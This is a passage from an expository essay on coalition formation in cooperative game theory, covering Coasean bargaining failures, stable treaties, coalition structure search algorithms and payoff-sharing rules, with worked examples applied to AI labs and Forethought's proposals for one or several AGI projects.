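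In this example the factories have the right to make smoke. If the laundry instead had the right to forbid it, and the factories couldn't run without making smoke, A and B would earn nothing unless C agreed. A division that gave all 40,000 to C would then be stable. The legal rule therefore determines whether a stable deal exists, whereas Coase had argued that it affects only who pays whom.

Coase replied in the same year that a world without transaction costs is of little interest in itself, and that he had used it as a step towards studying the costs of real deals. This is a fair account of his aims, but the objection still holds in the world the theorem describes. Krier's agents, which negotiate quickly and cheaply, would be much closer to that world than two factories and a laundry are, and they could also make counteroffers more easily.

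Endless counteroffers are also a different failure from a settled bloc, because the firms can keep switching only if they can leave each deal. If the first pair to sign is permanently bound, the switching stops, and the three firms earn 39,000 in total instead of 40,000, whichever pair signed.

### Leaving while the others stay together

An organiser who pays its partners nothing may still form the wrong coalition, because its payoff can depend on what the remaining parties do next. Ray and Vohra show this with a six-party example in which the organiser keeps all of its coalition's worth and only three kinds of coalition structure yield any payoff.

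| Coalition sizes | Worth of each coalition | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 4 each | 8 |
| 3, 2 and 1 | 2 for the three, 5 for the two, 0.5 for the one | 7.5 |
| 2, 2, 1 and 1 | 3 for each pair, 0.5 for each loner | 7 |

Two groups of three would be best. But once the first organiser has formed a group of three, the next one earns 5 by forming a pair and only 4 by forming another group of three. The first organiser foresees that the next would choose a pair, leaving it with 2, so it forms a pair itself and earns 3 after the next organiser also forms a pair. The total is 7, the lowest of the three outcomes, even though neither organiser had to share anything with its partner.

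In the free-rider game, the outside effect breaks up the grand coalition even though it is efficient. All three parties get 12 each if they cooperate. If one commits to staying alone, the other two stay together, since they get 7 each as a pair and only 6 each apart, and the loner gets 16. Dividing the total of 36 differently doesn't solve this, because any of the three could be the loner, so each would need at least 16 to stay, or 48 in all. One party therefore leaves, and the total drops to 30.

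The three-firm cartel held together because if one firm had left, the other two would have split up as well. Here the remaining two stay together, and a pair may do so even when its members get much less than they would under full cooperation. In another example from Ray and Vohra, each of three parties gets 1 under full cooperation and nothing if all are apart. If one party leaves, it gets 2 and each of the other two gets 0.25. They stay together because 0.25 is better than nothing. Chander's answer was that the pair should break up for a while to bring the loner back. If the loner's departure is irreversible, breaking up can't do that, and the pair gets nothing while apart.

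Muthoo (2020), in *Cooperation in a State of Anarchy*, finds the same problem among three players who produce goods and may steal from one another, but can agree not to. Players work harder when they expect to keep more of what they make, so an agreement among all three is best for them in total. An agreement between two also makes those two work harder, but the third can then steal from both. If the players are identical, all three cooperate unless a player does better stealing from a pair than belonging to the full agreement, and the pair prefers its agreement to none.

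The second condition doesn't always hold. Take a simplified version in which the players are equally good at fighting, and producing an amount $y$ takes $y^2/2$ units of effort. Each player gets 0.50 under full cooperation. A player who left to steal from the others would get 0.56 if those two kept their agreement. But they would get only 0.24 each by keeping it, less than the 0.28 that everyone gets with no agreement. They would therefore drop it, the player who left would also end up with 0.28, and so nobody leaves. Whether free-riding breaks up the grand coalition depends on how badly the remaining cooperators do after someone leaves.

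### Four regions split and five don't

With more parties, each one has to predict a longer chain of departures. Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, follow the chain for $n$ identical regions that can reduce pollution. A reduction of $z$ by any region is worth $z$ to every region and costs the one that makes it $z^2/2$. A region alone ignores the benefit to others and reduces by 1. Each member of a coalition of $s$ regions takes the benefit to all $s$ into account and reduces by $s$, so the coalition reduces pollution by $s^2$ in total. If the coalitions have sizes $s_1, s_2, \dots$, a member of coalition $i$ gets

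$$\sum_j s_j^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}s_i^2.$$

The regions form coalitions one at a time, and no coalition can change afterwards. With two regions, each gets 2 if they join and 1.5 if they stay apart, so they join. With three, a region that stays alone knows that the other two will join each other. It gets $1 + 4 - 0.5 = 4.5$, the same as in the grand coalition, and Ray and Vohra assume that a tie goes to the larger group, so all three join. With four, a region that stays alone knows that the other three will join each other. It gets 9.5, compared with 8 in the grand coalition, so one region stays out.

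This failure with four regions makes five regions cooperate. If one of the five leaves, the remaining four will split into one and three, and the first leaver will get only 10.5 instead of the 12.5 it would have had by staying.

| Regions | Payoff each if all join | Best payoff from committing to a smaller group first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | All join |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | All join |
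| 4 | 8 | 9.5 | 1 and 3 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 11 | All join |
| 6 | 18 | 25.5 | 1 and 5 |
| 7 | 24.5 | 27 | 2 and 5 |
| 8 | 32 | 29.5 | All join |

After eight, the grand coalition forms again with 13 regions and then with 20. Cartels show a similar pattern. Ray and Vohra studied markets with up to nine identical firms and found that the full cartel fails with five to eight firms but can hold with nine. A large group survives when the groups left after a member quits would themselves be unstable. The exact numbers depend on the formulas and on the parties being identical, so they don't indicate whether, for example, five real developers would cooperate more easily than four.

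Ray and Vohra also show that the losses in the pollution model are limited. If the regions expected a very bad outcome, one of them would propose the grand coalition and the rest would accept, so the regions never all stay apart. When they do split, no two coalitions have the same size, and the largest contains more than half of the regions. A hundred regions form at most seven coalitions. With the cost used here, the total payoff is always more than a third of the maximum and often much closer to it. Ten regions split into coalitions of two and eight, for a total payoff of 420 out of a possible 500.

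The kind of bargaining Coase described can fail to keep the four regions together, even though the grand coalition would produce 32 and the split produces only 26, with 9.5 for the loner and 5.5 for each of the other three. Before anyone has left, each region can threaten to be the loner, and 32 isn't enough to give all four 9.5. Once one region has left, the other three could afford to pay it to come back, if it still can. A region that has filled up with factories built without pollution controls may be unable to return except at great expense.

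### Staying away from the table

Bargaining can also fail because parties choose not to take part. Dixit and Olson (1997) argue in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* that if agreements are really voluntary, joining the negotiations must be voluntary too. In their model, each party first decides independently whether to take part, and those who do then bargain as Coase describes. Parties who stay away contribute nothing but still enjoy any public good the others provide.

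In an invented example, a safety-testing facility is worth 10 to each of three labs and costs 15. One lab won't build it alone, but two will at 7.5 each, and three would pay 5 each. A lab that expects both others to join does better by staying out, because it gets the full 10 for free instead of a net gain of 5. A lab that expects exactly one other to join should join too, because a net gain of 2.5 is better than no facility.

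If the labs can't coordinate, they may each take part with some probability $p$. They are willing to do this when taking part and staying away have the same expected payoff:

$$5p^2 + 2.5 \times 2p(1-p) = 10p^2,$$

which gives $p = 1/2$. At least two labs then turn up only half the time. In the other half there is no facility, although all three would have gained from one. The problem gets worse as the group grows. With ten labs and the same cost and benefit, each takes part about 9% of the time, and they build the facility only about 24% of the time, even though two willing labs would still be enough.

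The outcome depends heavily on the labs choosing at the same time. If they choose one after another and can see the earlier choices, the first stays out, and the other two build the facility because they realise that nobody else will. This is efficient, because the facility costs the same however many labs pay for it. Ray and Vohra likewise argue that the simultaneous choices in Dixit and Olson's model allow a coordination failure that the step-by-step bargaining in their own model rules out. Dixit and Olson found equilibria ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small costs of making a deal eliminated the efficient one.

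In *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, Hong and Lim (2016) had people play this two-stage game. The outcome fell short of full efficiency, as Dixit and Olson predicted.

### Why stable treaties are small, or achieve little

Economists who study environmental treaties usually narrow the question to a single treaty. They assume that every country outside it acts alone and look for a number of members that would last. A treaty is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving while the rest remain, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco took this approach in 1993, as did Scott Barrett in 1994.

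The pollution model above shows how strict these conditions are. If $s$ of the $n$ countries sign, they reduce pollution by $s^2$ between them and the others by 1 each. A member gets $s^2/2 + n - s$. If it leaves, the treaty shrinks to $s - 1$ members, and the leaver gets $(s-1)^2 + (n - s + 1) - 1/2$. Staying is at least as good when

$$s^2 - 4s + 3 \le 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad (s-1)(s-3) \le 0.$$

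No treaty with more than three members is internally stable, whether there are ten countries or two hundred. A treaty of three is also externally stable, because an outsider gets $n + 5.5$ by staying out and only $n + 4$ by joining. With ten countries, the treaty raises the total payoff from 95 to 143, while full cooperation would raise it to 500.

With the same ten countries and the same payoffs, Ray and Vohra's bargaining model gave coalitions of two and eight and a total of 420. The difference comes from what a country expects to happen if it stays out. The treaty analysis assumes that the remaining coalitions don't change, as Ray and Vohra say of Carraro and Siniscalco's version. In Ray and Vohra's own model, if a country refuses to join the group of eight, the other seven split into two and five, and expecting this leads it to join. Their model also lets countries form a second coalition,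 while the treaty analysis allows only one. The Kyoto Protocol fits the treaty economists' assumption better, since it went ahead without the United States, but it is a single case.

Barrett found that a stable treaty can have many members, but only when full cooperation would gain the countries little. A simpler model may explain why. Each of ten countries decides whether to cut its emissions. A cut is worth 1 to every country and costs $c$ to the one that makes it, where $c$ is more than 1, so no country cuts on its own. Treaty members will cut if there are at least $c$ of them.

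| Cost of a cut | Size of stable treaty | Each member's gain | Each outsider's gain | Total gain | Total gain if all ten cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 22.5 | 75 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 |

The stable treaty is the smallest one whose members gain from cutting. If one of them leaves, the rest stop cutting and the leaver loses its gain of 0.5. In any larger treaty, a member can leave and the others will still cut. When cuts are cheap, three members are enough to make cutting worthwhile, so the treaty stays at three and the world misses most of a possible gain of 75. When cuts are expensive, the treaty needs nine members and comes close to the maximum gain, which is only 15.

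## The case that separate groups are worth more than one

All the blocs described so far produced less in total than full cooperation would have. But in a game that isn't superadditive, separate groups may produce the most.

Aumann and Dreze (1974), in *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures*, compared the grand coalition with the highest total that the parties could reach under any coalition structure:

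$$\hat v(N) = \max_{\pi} \sum_{S \in \pi} v(S).$$

If $v(N)$ is lower than the total value of the best set of separate groups, the grand coalition is inefficient, and "a major incentive for its formation is absent". Aumann and Dreze don't claim that the best structure will form instead. If the parties stay apart because they communicate badly, they may also fail to find the best way to divide into groups.

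### Why a merged group can be worth less

Aumann and Dreze admit that superadditivity is intuitively compelling, but argue that a real game can lack it. Acting together may be difficult, costly or illegal, or the parties may not want to for personal reasons. If the law bans coalitions of $n$ or more parties, for example, one can set the worth of any such coalition at minus infinity. A merger may also require one group to pay another to join, and such payments may be illegal, limited or expensive to arrange.

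Poor communication, antitrust law and personal ties were already standard explanations for why people divide into groups. Aumann and Dreze object that these obstacles should also weaken the parties' threats. If the law stops A and C from joining, A can't demand more from B by threatening to leave for C. They therefore include the obstacles in each possible group's worth, which affects both the groups that form and the shares members can demand.

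Merging can also weaken incentives. In Aumann and Dreze's example, two farmers who pool their work and share the proceeds may each take less care, so they produce less even if they divide the labour more efficiently. Suppose a farmer who puts in effort $e$ grows a crop worth $e$, at a personal cost of $e^2/2$. A farmer who keeps his whole crop chooses $e = 1$ and is left with 0.5, so two separate farmers have 1 between them. If they merge, split the crop equally and can't see how hard the other works, each keeps only half of what he adds, so he chooses $e = 0.5$ and is left with 0.375. The total falls to 0.75.

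If dividing the labour makes the same effort produce $g$ times as much, $n$ farmers gain by merging only when

$$g^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{2n}\right) > \frac{n}{2}.$$

Two farmers need $g$ above about 1.15, which a sensible division of labour might achieve. Ten farmers need it above 2.29, because each would keep only a tenth of what he added.

Whether separate groups are efficient can also depend on what the payoffs include. Aumann and Dreze thought that American universities could probably absorb all of Israel's academics and pay them considerably more. The academics stay because they prefer to live in their own country. This division into countries is inefficient if payoffs include only salaries, but it may be efficient if they also include the preference for home. Aumann and Dreze add that the academics might agree to leave this preference out of salary negotiations. Otherwise, those most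 attached to their country would be paid less, because their threats to leave would be the least credible.

### The cost of working out a joint plan

Even parties who trust each other have to work out what to do together. Two delivery firms can save fuel by pooling their vans and parcels, but the joint routes are much harder to plan. One van can visit 10 addresses in about 3.6 million orders, and 20 addresses in about 2.4 quintillion. Routing software doesn't try them all, but it still takes longer to find a good plan for a larger problem.

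Sandholm and Lesser (1995), in *Coalition Formation Among Bounded Rational Agents*, studied software agents that pay for their computing. Such agents shouldn't look for a perfect plan if the extra computing costs more than the improvement is worth. The best coalition structure depends on the price of computing and on how quickly the agents' algorithms improve a plan. In an invented example, two delivery firms can choose among three ways of planning a day's work.

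| Plan | Driving cost | Computing cost | Total | Total if computing costs a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate plans | 200 | 10 | 210 | 201 |
| Rough joint plan | 195 | 20 | 215 | 197 |
| Thorough joint plan | 180 | 50 | 230 | 185 |

The firms do better with separate plans when computing is expensive, but a thorough joint plan saves them 16 a day when it is cheap. A fuller version of the work, Sandholm and Lesser's *Coalitions among computationally bounded agents* (1997), applied the theory to real delivery data from five dispatch centres.

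However, a merged firm could keep making two separate plans and still spend only 210. The cost of computing can therefore make a merger pointless, but a merger is harmful only if it adds some other cost. *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees* (Sandholm, Larson and colleagues, 1999) lists several such costs, including communication within the larger group and possible antitrust penalties. It also notes that agents with a deadline may not have time to coordinate a large group. A merged firm may also have to spend something to find out whether a joint plan is worthwhile. Experiments would have to measure how much these costs reduce the output of real teams of AI agents.

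### Copying the separate groups

The usual defence of superadditivity is that a merged group can still act as its parts would separately, as the merged firm does when it keeps two plans. By the same argument, all the parties in the grand coalition can sign a contract to act as separate groups would.

Suppose each of six labs would gain 10 from having its systems tested. A group needs one testing facility, which costs 12, and every pair of labs in the group spends 2 on coordination. A lab on its own skips testing and is worth 0.

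| Coalition sizes | Gain from testing | Facilities | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| 4 and 2 | 60 | 24 | 14 | 22 |
| 3 and 3 | 60 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| 2, 2 and 2 | 60 | 36 | 6 | 18 |

If signing a contract costs nothing, the grand coalition can be worth 24, as much as two groups of three. All six labs could sign a single contract to build two facilities, with three labs using each one and no coordination between the two sets. The figure of 18 is the worth of a group of six run in one particular, inefficient way.

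Copying also works in the usual models of coalitions with outside effects. Ray and Vohra explain that economists often derive the worths in a partition function from a game in which every party chooses an action. A coalition of all the parties can choose any combination of actions, including the one separate coalitions would have ended up with. So the grand coalition is always efficient in these games, whether or not it forms.

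This defence applies only to a coalition that includes everyone affected. The cartel of three firms had the highest total profit of any structure, but that total left out the buyers. Their gain is the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay, and it can be calculated from the same demand curve and added to the total.

| Independent sellers | Sellers' total profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
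|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| 2 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| 3 | 27 | 40.5 | 67.5 |

With the buyers included, the cartel is the worst of the three. A coalition of sellers and buyers could do even better than three competing sellers, reaching a total of 72 by setting the price equal to the cost and paying the sellers a fixed fee. But thousands of buyers can't easily sign a contract, and some may not be customers yet. A merger of all the firms in an industry is therefore a bloc within a larger game, and the copying argument doesn't show that it is efficient.

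### When a contract can't copy competition

A coalition can use a contract to copy separate groups only if the contract can specify what those groups would do. The two farmers could form one coalition and agree that each will work his own land and keep his own crop. This would bring their total back to 1, but they would lose the gains from dividing the labour. If they work the same fields to get those gains, nobody can tell whose effort produced what, so the contract can't reward each farmer for his own work.

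AI developers would have a similar problem. Two rival labs may look hard for flaws in each other's systems, because each can win customers by finding one. A merged lab can assign two teams to look for flaws, but its managers can't list in advance the flaws the teams should find or easily check how hard they looked. The lab could pay a prize for each flaw, but to match a rival's incentive, the prize would have to be as large as the business the rival could win, and the lab would be paying for bad news about its own product.

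None of this can happen if information is complete and binding agreements cost nothing, as Ray (2007) assumes in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*. The farmers could then write the right amount of effort into their contract. Ray says he doesn't believe these assumptions always hold.

The promise to act as separate groups also has to last. Suppose a hospital can spend 3 to adapt its records to AI systems from either of two labs, and would then gain 10 from using them. If the labs compete and charge 4, the hospital is left with 3 and the labs have 4 between them, for a total of 7. If the labs instead merge but promise to go on competing, the merged lab can break the promise once the hospital has spent the 3. It can then charge almost 10, so the hospital loses nearly 3. A hospital that foresees this won't adapt its records, and the total is 0.

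According to Ray and Vohra, letting parties renegotiate can restore efficiency if agreements don't affect outsiders, but not in general. Renegotiation is also a problem for a contract that imitates competition, because the merged labs will want to rewrite it once customers depend on them. In Ray and Vohra's framework, rewriting an agreement requires the consent of those who signed it, so a hospital that signed could refuse, but future customers and the general public could not, because they haven't signed.

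Separate labs can also merge or agree on prices later, so separate ownership helps only to the extent that outsiders would notice and competition law would stop them.

### One AI project or several

Some proposals for governing AI would combine all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) into a single project. AGI means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. The project would be a grand coalition of Western developers but only a bloc globally, since China would be outside it. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several in detail. It comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of very advanced AI.

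Merging Western AI developers could shrink the West's lead over China. One argument for merging is that pooling computing power would enlarge that lead, giving the West time to slow down when the systems became dangerous. But suppose the West would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 36, and pooling cuts the West's time to 18. The lead grows from 12 months to 18. If China responds by pooling its own resources and gets there in 28 months, the lead shrinks to 10. Forethought considers such a response likely. It adds that a single project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and that China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had merged its developers to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause, even with a larger lead.

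A merger would also end most of the racing between Western developers, who may neglect safety to get ahead of one another. Forethought expects this benefit to be smaller than it looks, because teams within one project could still race and regulation could limit racing between separate projects. Competition can also improve safety when developers examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or win customers with safer products. Safer products win customers only if customers want safety and can recognise it.

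A single project might be more likely to have its model stolen than several separate projects would be. Forethought expects it to attract earlier and more serious attacks. It could also become so large that it had more staff and buildings to protect than the separate projects combined. On the other hand, it would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them. If three projects each had an independent 10% chance of losing their model to thieves, the chance of at least one theft would be $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%, so a single project would be safer if its own risk was below 27%.

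Having more projects adds to the risk of theft, since theft from any of them is dangerous, but other projects can reduce the risk of abuse of power by exposing it. Forethought worries that someone inside a single project could secretly make its AI loyal to a small group, with few outside experts able to notice. If two rival projects each had an independent 50% chance of noticing, the plot would go undetected a quarter of the time. The real chance of detection may be much lower, because rivals can't see everything inside another company, but a single project would have no rivals to notice the plot.

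Forethought's main reason for keeping the projects separate is to avoid concentrating power. A single project would have no Western competitor and would probably work more closely with the US government. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI. Forethought concludes that centralising is probably harmful overall, but calls the question very unclear and says nobody should be confident that centralising would be good.

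Forethought also considers a version of the copying argument, in which a single project trains the models and lets many companies adapt them and compete to sell them. Rules could limit the project's profits, its lobbying and its ties to the government. Forethought objects that these rules would be a matter of policy, while separate companies must compete to survive. An extremely powerful project could drop the rules. This objection is strong if separate projects would stay roughly equal. If one of them would pull far ahead anyway, keeping them separate would do much less to limit its power, and Forethought accepts that this affects the comparison.

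### Dividing control of a single project

A later note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), tentatively favours a joint project, but one run by several democratic countries. The author thinks most of the benefit would come from the project's monopoly on developing AGI, which would let it slow down, and from preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

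The project would be modelled on Intelsat, which a group of countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All members would agree to stop training the most advanced models outside the project, which would pay one or more companies to train them. Non-members that also stopped such training would get some equity and cheap, restricted access to the AI.

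The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, so the United States would need at least five of the other eight founders to agree. The others could not pass a major decision against it, because they would have at most 48% of the votes.

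The note proposes safeguards that don't depend on the United States keeping its word. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. If it proved technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. These measures only partly address the weakness that Forethought had found in written rules for a single project, since half the computing would be on American soil, where the government might be able to disable the switches. The author expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

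The two notes reach different conclusions but mostly share the same concern. The 2024 note compares several Western projects with one closely tied to the US government. The 2026 note compares an international project with a purely American one, with regulated private companies and with a project led by the United Nations. Its case is strongest against the purely American project, because an international one would limit what any single country could do. Its case against regulated companies is weaker, and it lists concentrated power, bureaucracy and bad decisions as the main reasons for doubt.

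Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that the first AGI project might become a world government, and argues that its arrangements should therefore be explicitly temporary. The draft treaty in the 2026 note would require a permanent settlement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This avoids fixing the terms too early, but the members would then renegotiate after AGI had changed how much each could gain by leaving.

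Developers may not need to combine all their work. In its series on international projects, Forethought also suggests limiting only the most dangerous capabilities, particularly the ability to do AI research, while promoting helpful ones such as forecasting. One project could then control the dangerous work while separate companies competed over the rest. The author isn't sure this is technically feasible, because developers would have to improve an AI's forecasting without also making it much better at AI research.

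## Choosing the groups and dividing the gains when blocs do better

When separate groups produce more than the grand coalition, the parties have to find out which groups produce the most. Each group then has to divide its earnings so that no member would rather leave. An example with four labs is enough to show both problems.

Alone, lab 1 is worth 4, lab 2 is worth 2, and labs 3 and 4 are worth 3 each. Labs 1 and 2 are worth 10 as a pair, and labs 3 and 4 are worth 8. All four in one project are worth only 15, perhaps because coordinating them is expensive. Any other group gains nothing by joining, so it is worth the most its members could earn by splitting into smaller groups or working alone. For example, labs 1, 2 and 3 are worth 13, with 10 from labs 1 and 2 as a pair and 3 from lab 3 alone.

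The two pairs together earn 18, more than any other structure. If all four labs joined, they would have 15 to divide. Labs 1 and 2 would need at least 10 to stay, and labs 3 and 4 at least 8, so no division can keep all four together and the core is empty. But the two pairs are stable if lab 1 gets 6 and the others get 4 each, because no group could then earn more by regrouping.

### Searching for the best structure

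Four labs can form 15 possible structures, and ten agents can form 115,975. Sandholm and colleagues asked how many structures a search must examine before it can guarantee anything about the best one it has found. They assumed that no coalition is worth less than zero. A coalition that appears in none of the examined structures could be worth more than all the others combined, so the search must include every coalition at least once.

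The quickest way is to examine the grand coalition and then every division into two groups. Every smaller coalition appears in one of these divisions, with everyone else in the other group. For $a$ agents, this takes

$$1 + \frac{2^a - 2}{2} = 2^{a-1}$$

structures, which is 512 for ten agents, or 0.44% of the total. Sandholm and colleagues proved that no other search can guarantee anything after so few.

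The best structure found so far is then worth at least $1/a$ of the true best. To see why, let $m$ be the worth of the most valuable coalition. The true best structure contains at most $a$ coalitions, so it is worth at most $am$. The search has already covered a structure that includes the most valuable coalition, and that structure is worth at least $m$.

The result can be this bad. If each of ten agents is worth 1 alone and every larger group is worth nothing, the agents earn 10 by staying apart but at most 1 if they split into two groups.

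Examining just one more structure, with everyone alone, rules out this case and raises the guarantee from a tenth to a fifth. The agents might still do best in five pairs worth 1 each, because the search has never seen two of those pairs in the same structure. It next examines all structures with nine coalitions, then those with eight, and so on. For ten agents, the formula that Sandholm and colleagues derived gives these guarantees:

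| Structures examined | Share of all structures | Best found is worth at least |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.44% | a tenth of the true best |
| 513 | 0.44% | a fifth |
| 1,308 | 1.1% | a third |
| 30,015 | 26% | half |
| 115,975 | 100% | all of it |

In the four-lab game, the first eight structures include the two pairs, which earn 18 in total. But a search that measures only each structure's total doesn't reveal how much each coalition contributed. For example, lab 1 and a group of the other three earn 14 in total, so lab 1 alone could be worth anything up to 14. Likewise, labs 2, 3 and 4 could be worth up to 14, 16 and 16, so the four labs working separately might earn as much as 60. The search therefore continues until it has examined all 15 structures.

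### What current algorithms reach

A search that can look up each coalition's worth separately can use dynamic programming, which solves small groups first and reuses the answers for larger ones. For each group, it compares the group's own worth with the most its members could earn by splitting in two. In the four-lab game, it keeps labs 1 and 2 together because 10 is more than 4 + 2, and labs 3 and 4 together because 8 is more than 3 + 3. It then splits the group of all four into those two pairs because 10 + 8 is more than 15, the worth of the whole group.

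Twenty agents can be divided into coalitions in about 52 trillion ways. Dynamic programming needs only about 1.7 billion comparisons, but that number still roughly triples with each extra agent. *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2014) adds that the method needs a lot of memory and gives no answer until it finishes.

Newer algorithms combine dynamic programming with a way of skipping many structures at once. *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2024) presents one of them, SMART, which is designed to find the best structure every time. SMART sorts structures by the sizes of their coalitions and calculates the most that any structure with those sizes could earn. In the four-lab game, the best pair is worth 10, so two pairs could earn at most 20. This is the highest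 limit, so the algorithm starts there and checks the three ways of forming two pairs, the best of which earns 18.

| Coalition sizes | Upper limit on the total |
|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| 2, 1 and 1 | 10 + 4 + 4 = 18 |
| 3 and 1 | 13 + 4 = 17 |
| 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 |
| 4 | 15 |

No other sizes can beat 18, so the algorithm can stop without examining the other 12 structures.

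SMART was faster than earlier exact algorithms in every test Taguelmimt and colleagues ran. When it can skip little, though, its running time depends on dynamic programming, which took 1.7 seconds for 20 agents and 3,390 seconds, almost an hour, for 27. If the time kept tripling with each added agent, 40 agents would take about 170 years.

Exact algorithms can handle at most 30 to 40 agents, according to *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025). The paper's algorithm, SALDAE, can handle thousands but doesn't guarantee the best structure. It moves from one structure to another by splitting a group or merging two. Whenever it finds a better structure, it also tries those that lie between the new one and the previous best. On problems small enough to check, with the groups' worths drawn at random from one standard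 distribution, it found the best structure 91% of the time, compared with 7% and 5% for two rival methods. With hundreds of agents, nobody can check how far its answer is from the best.

In these tests, the worth of each coalition is known from the start. In practice, somebody would have to estimate it, and thirty agents have about a billion possible coalitions. If there were only a few AI developers, they could list all their possible structures on one page, but they still wouldn't know how much two rival labs would produce together.

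### Sharing each bloc's earnings

Suppose the four labs have settled on the two pairs. Aumann and Dreze proposed computing the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution, separately inside each bloc. Game theorists call the result the Aumann-Dreze value. In a pair, each member gets what it could earn alone plus half of what the two gain by joining, so lab 1 gets

$$4 + \tfrac{1}{2}(10 - 4 - 2) = 6.$$

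Labs 2, 3 and 4 get 4 each. The Shapley value for the whole game would instead give 5.25 to lab 1 and 3.25 to each of the others. These shares total only 15, because the calculation assumes that all four labs form one coalition. The pairs earn 18, so 3 would be left over.

Critics often complain that the Aumann-Dreze value ignores the offers a member could get from other blocs. Suppose labs 2 and 3 would be worth 9 together instead of 5. The original pairs are still the best structure, because the total would be only 16 if labs 2 and 3 joined. But the Aumann-Dreze value gives labs 2 and 3 only 8 between them, so they could do better by leaving their pairs and sharing 9.

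The complaint depends on labs 2 and 3 being free to share the 9 however they like. If the Aumann-Dreze value also set the split in their new pair, lab 2 would get 4 and lab 3 would get 5, so lab 2 would have no reason to move. *Coalition Formation and Stability* uses the value in this way to look for structures that no group would want to leave when the same rule sets everyone's share. This makes sense if someone can impose the rule on every bloc, as the designer of a system of software agents might, but independent labs could agree on 4.5 each.

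The kernel, a rule that Airiau describes as popular in research on software agents, takes outside offers into account. It compares what two members of a bloc could each do without the other. If $x_k$ is what party $k$ receives, define

$$s_{ij} = \max_{C \text{ with } i \text{ but not } j} \left( v(C) - \sum_{k \in C} x_k \right).$$

The quantity $s_{ij}$ is the most that any group containing $i$ but not $j$ would gain by leaving. In the kernel, $s_{ij}$ equals $s_{ji}$ for any two members of the same bloc, unless equality would require giving one of them less than it could earn alone.

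When labs 2 and 3 could earn 9 together, the kernel pays lab 1 4.67 and lab 2 5.33. Without lab 2, lab 1's best option is to work alone for 4, a loss of 0.67. Lab 2's best option without lab 1 is to join lab 3. Together they would earn 9, which is also 0.67 less than the 9.67 the kernel pays them in total. The option of joining lab 3 therefore raises lab 2's pay by 1.33 compared with the Aumann-Dreze value, even though lab 2 never takes it. In the original example, where labs 2 and 3 gain nothing by joining, both rules give 6, 4, 4 and 4.

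*Outside options, component efficiency, and stability* (Casajus, 2009) proposed a rule closer to the Shapley value. When a coalition splits, the members who stay together should all gain or lose the same amount. If labs 2 and 3 are worth 9 as a pair, the Shapley value for the whole game gives the four labs about 4.42, 3.75, 3.75 and 3.08. Labs 1 and 2 together get 8.17 but earn 10 as a pair, so the rule gives each of them another 0.92. Labs 3 and 4 get another 0.58 each.

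| Rule | Lab 1 | Lab 2 | Lab 3 | Lab 4 | Labs 2 and 3 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Dreze value | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Kernel | 4.67 | 5.33 | 4.33 | 3.67 | 9.67 |
| Casajus's rule | 5.33 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3.67 | 9 |

Under Casajus's rule, labs 2 and 3 get exactly 9, so they have nothing to gain by leaving. Casajus proved that every game has at least one coalition structure that is stable under this rule, but that structure may not be the most productive. In the three-lab game with a bonus of 0.2, each lab would get 0.4 in the grand coalition and 0.5 in a pair, so a pair is stable and the grand coalition is not.

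Casajus's rule can also give a share to a member that contributes nothing. If a fifth lab that adds nothing to any group belonged to the bloc of labs 1 and 2 in the original example, the rule would give it 0.5. Casajus and La Mura (2023), in *Null players, outside options, and stability*, proposed another rule that gives such a member nothing but still takes outside offers into account. They proved that it too always has a stable structure, as long as adding a member never lowers a coalition's worth.

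### Payments between blocs

All of these rules divide each bloc's earnings only among its own members. Riley, Atkinson and colleagues (2016), in *A Synergy Coalition Group based Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Coalition Formation*, also consider payments between blocs and repeat an argument from earlier work that these can be fairer. The best structure may leave an agent alone even though it could have joined several valuable groups. Without such payments, that agent gets no benefit from the cooperation that its absence makes possible.

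In the three-lab game with no bonus, for example, a pair and a lone lab earn 1 in total, as much as all three together. If A and B share the 1 equally and C gets nothing, A and C could leave and gain 0.5 between them. If A and B each give C a third of their earnings, all three labs get a third, and any pair that left would gain only 0.33 between them. The arrangement is still unstable, but the labs have less reason to break it. Riley and colleagues' algorithm finds the most productive structure, then divides its total so that the largest gain per member from leaving is as small as possible.

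### The cost of stability

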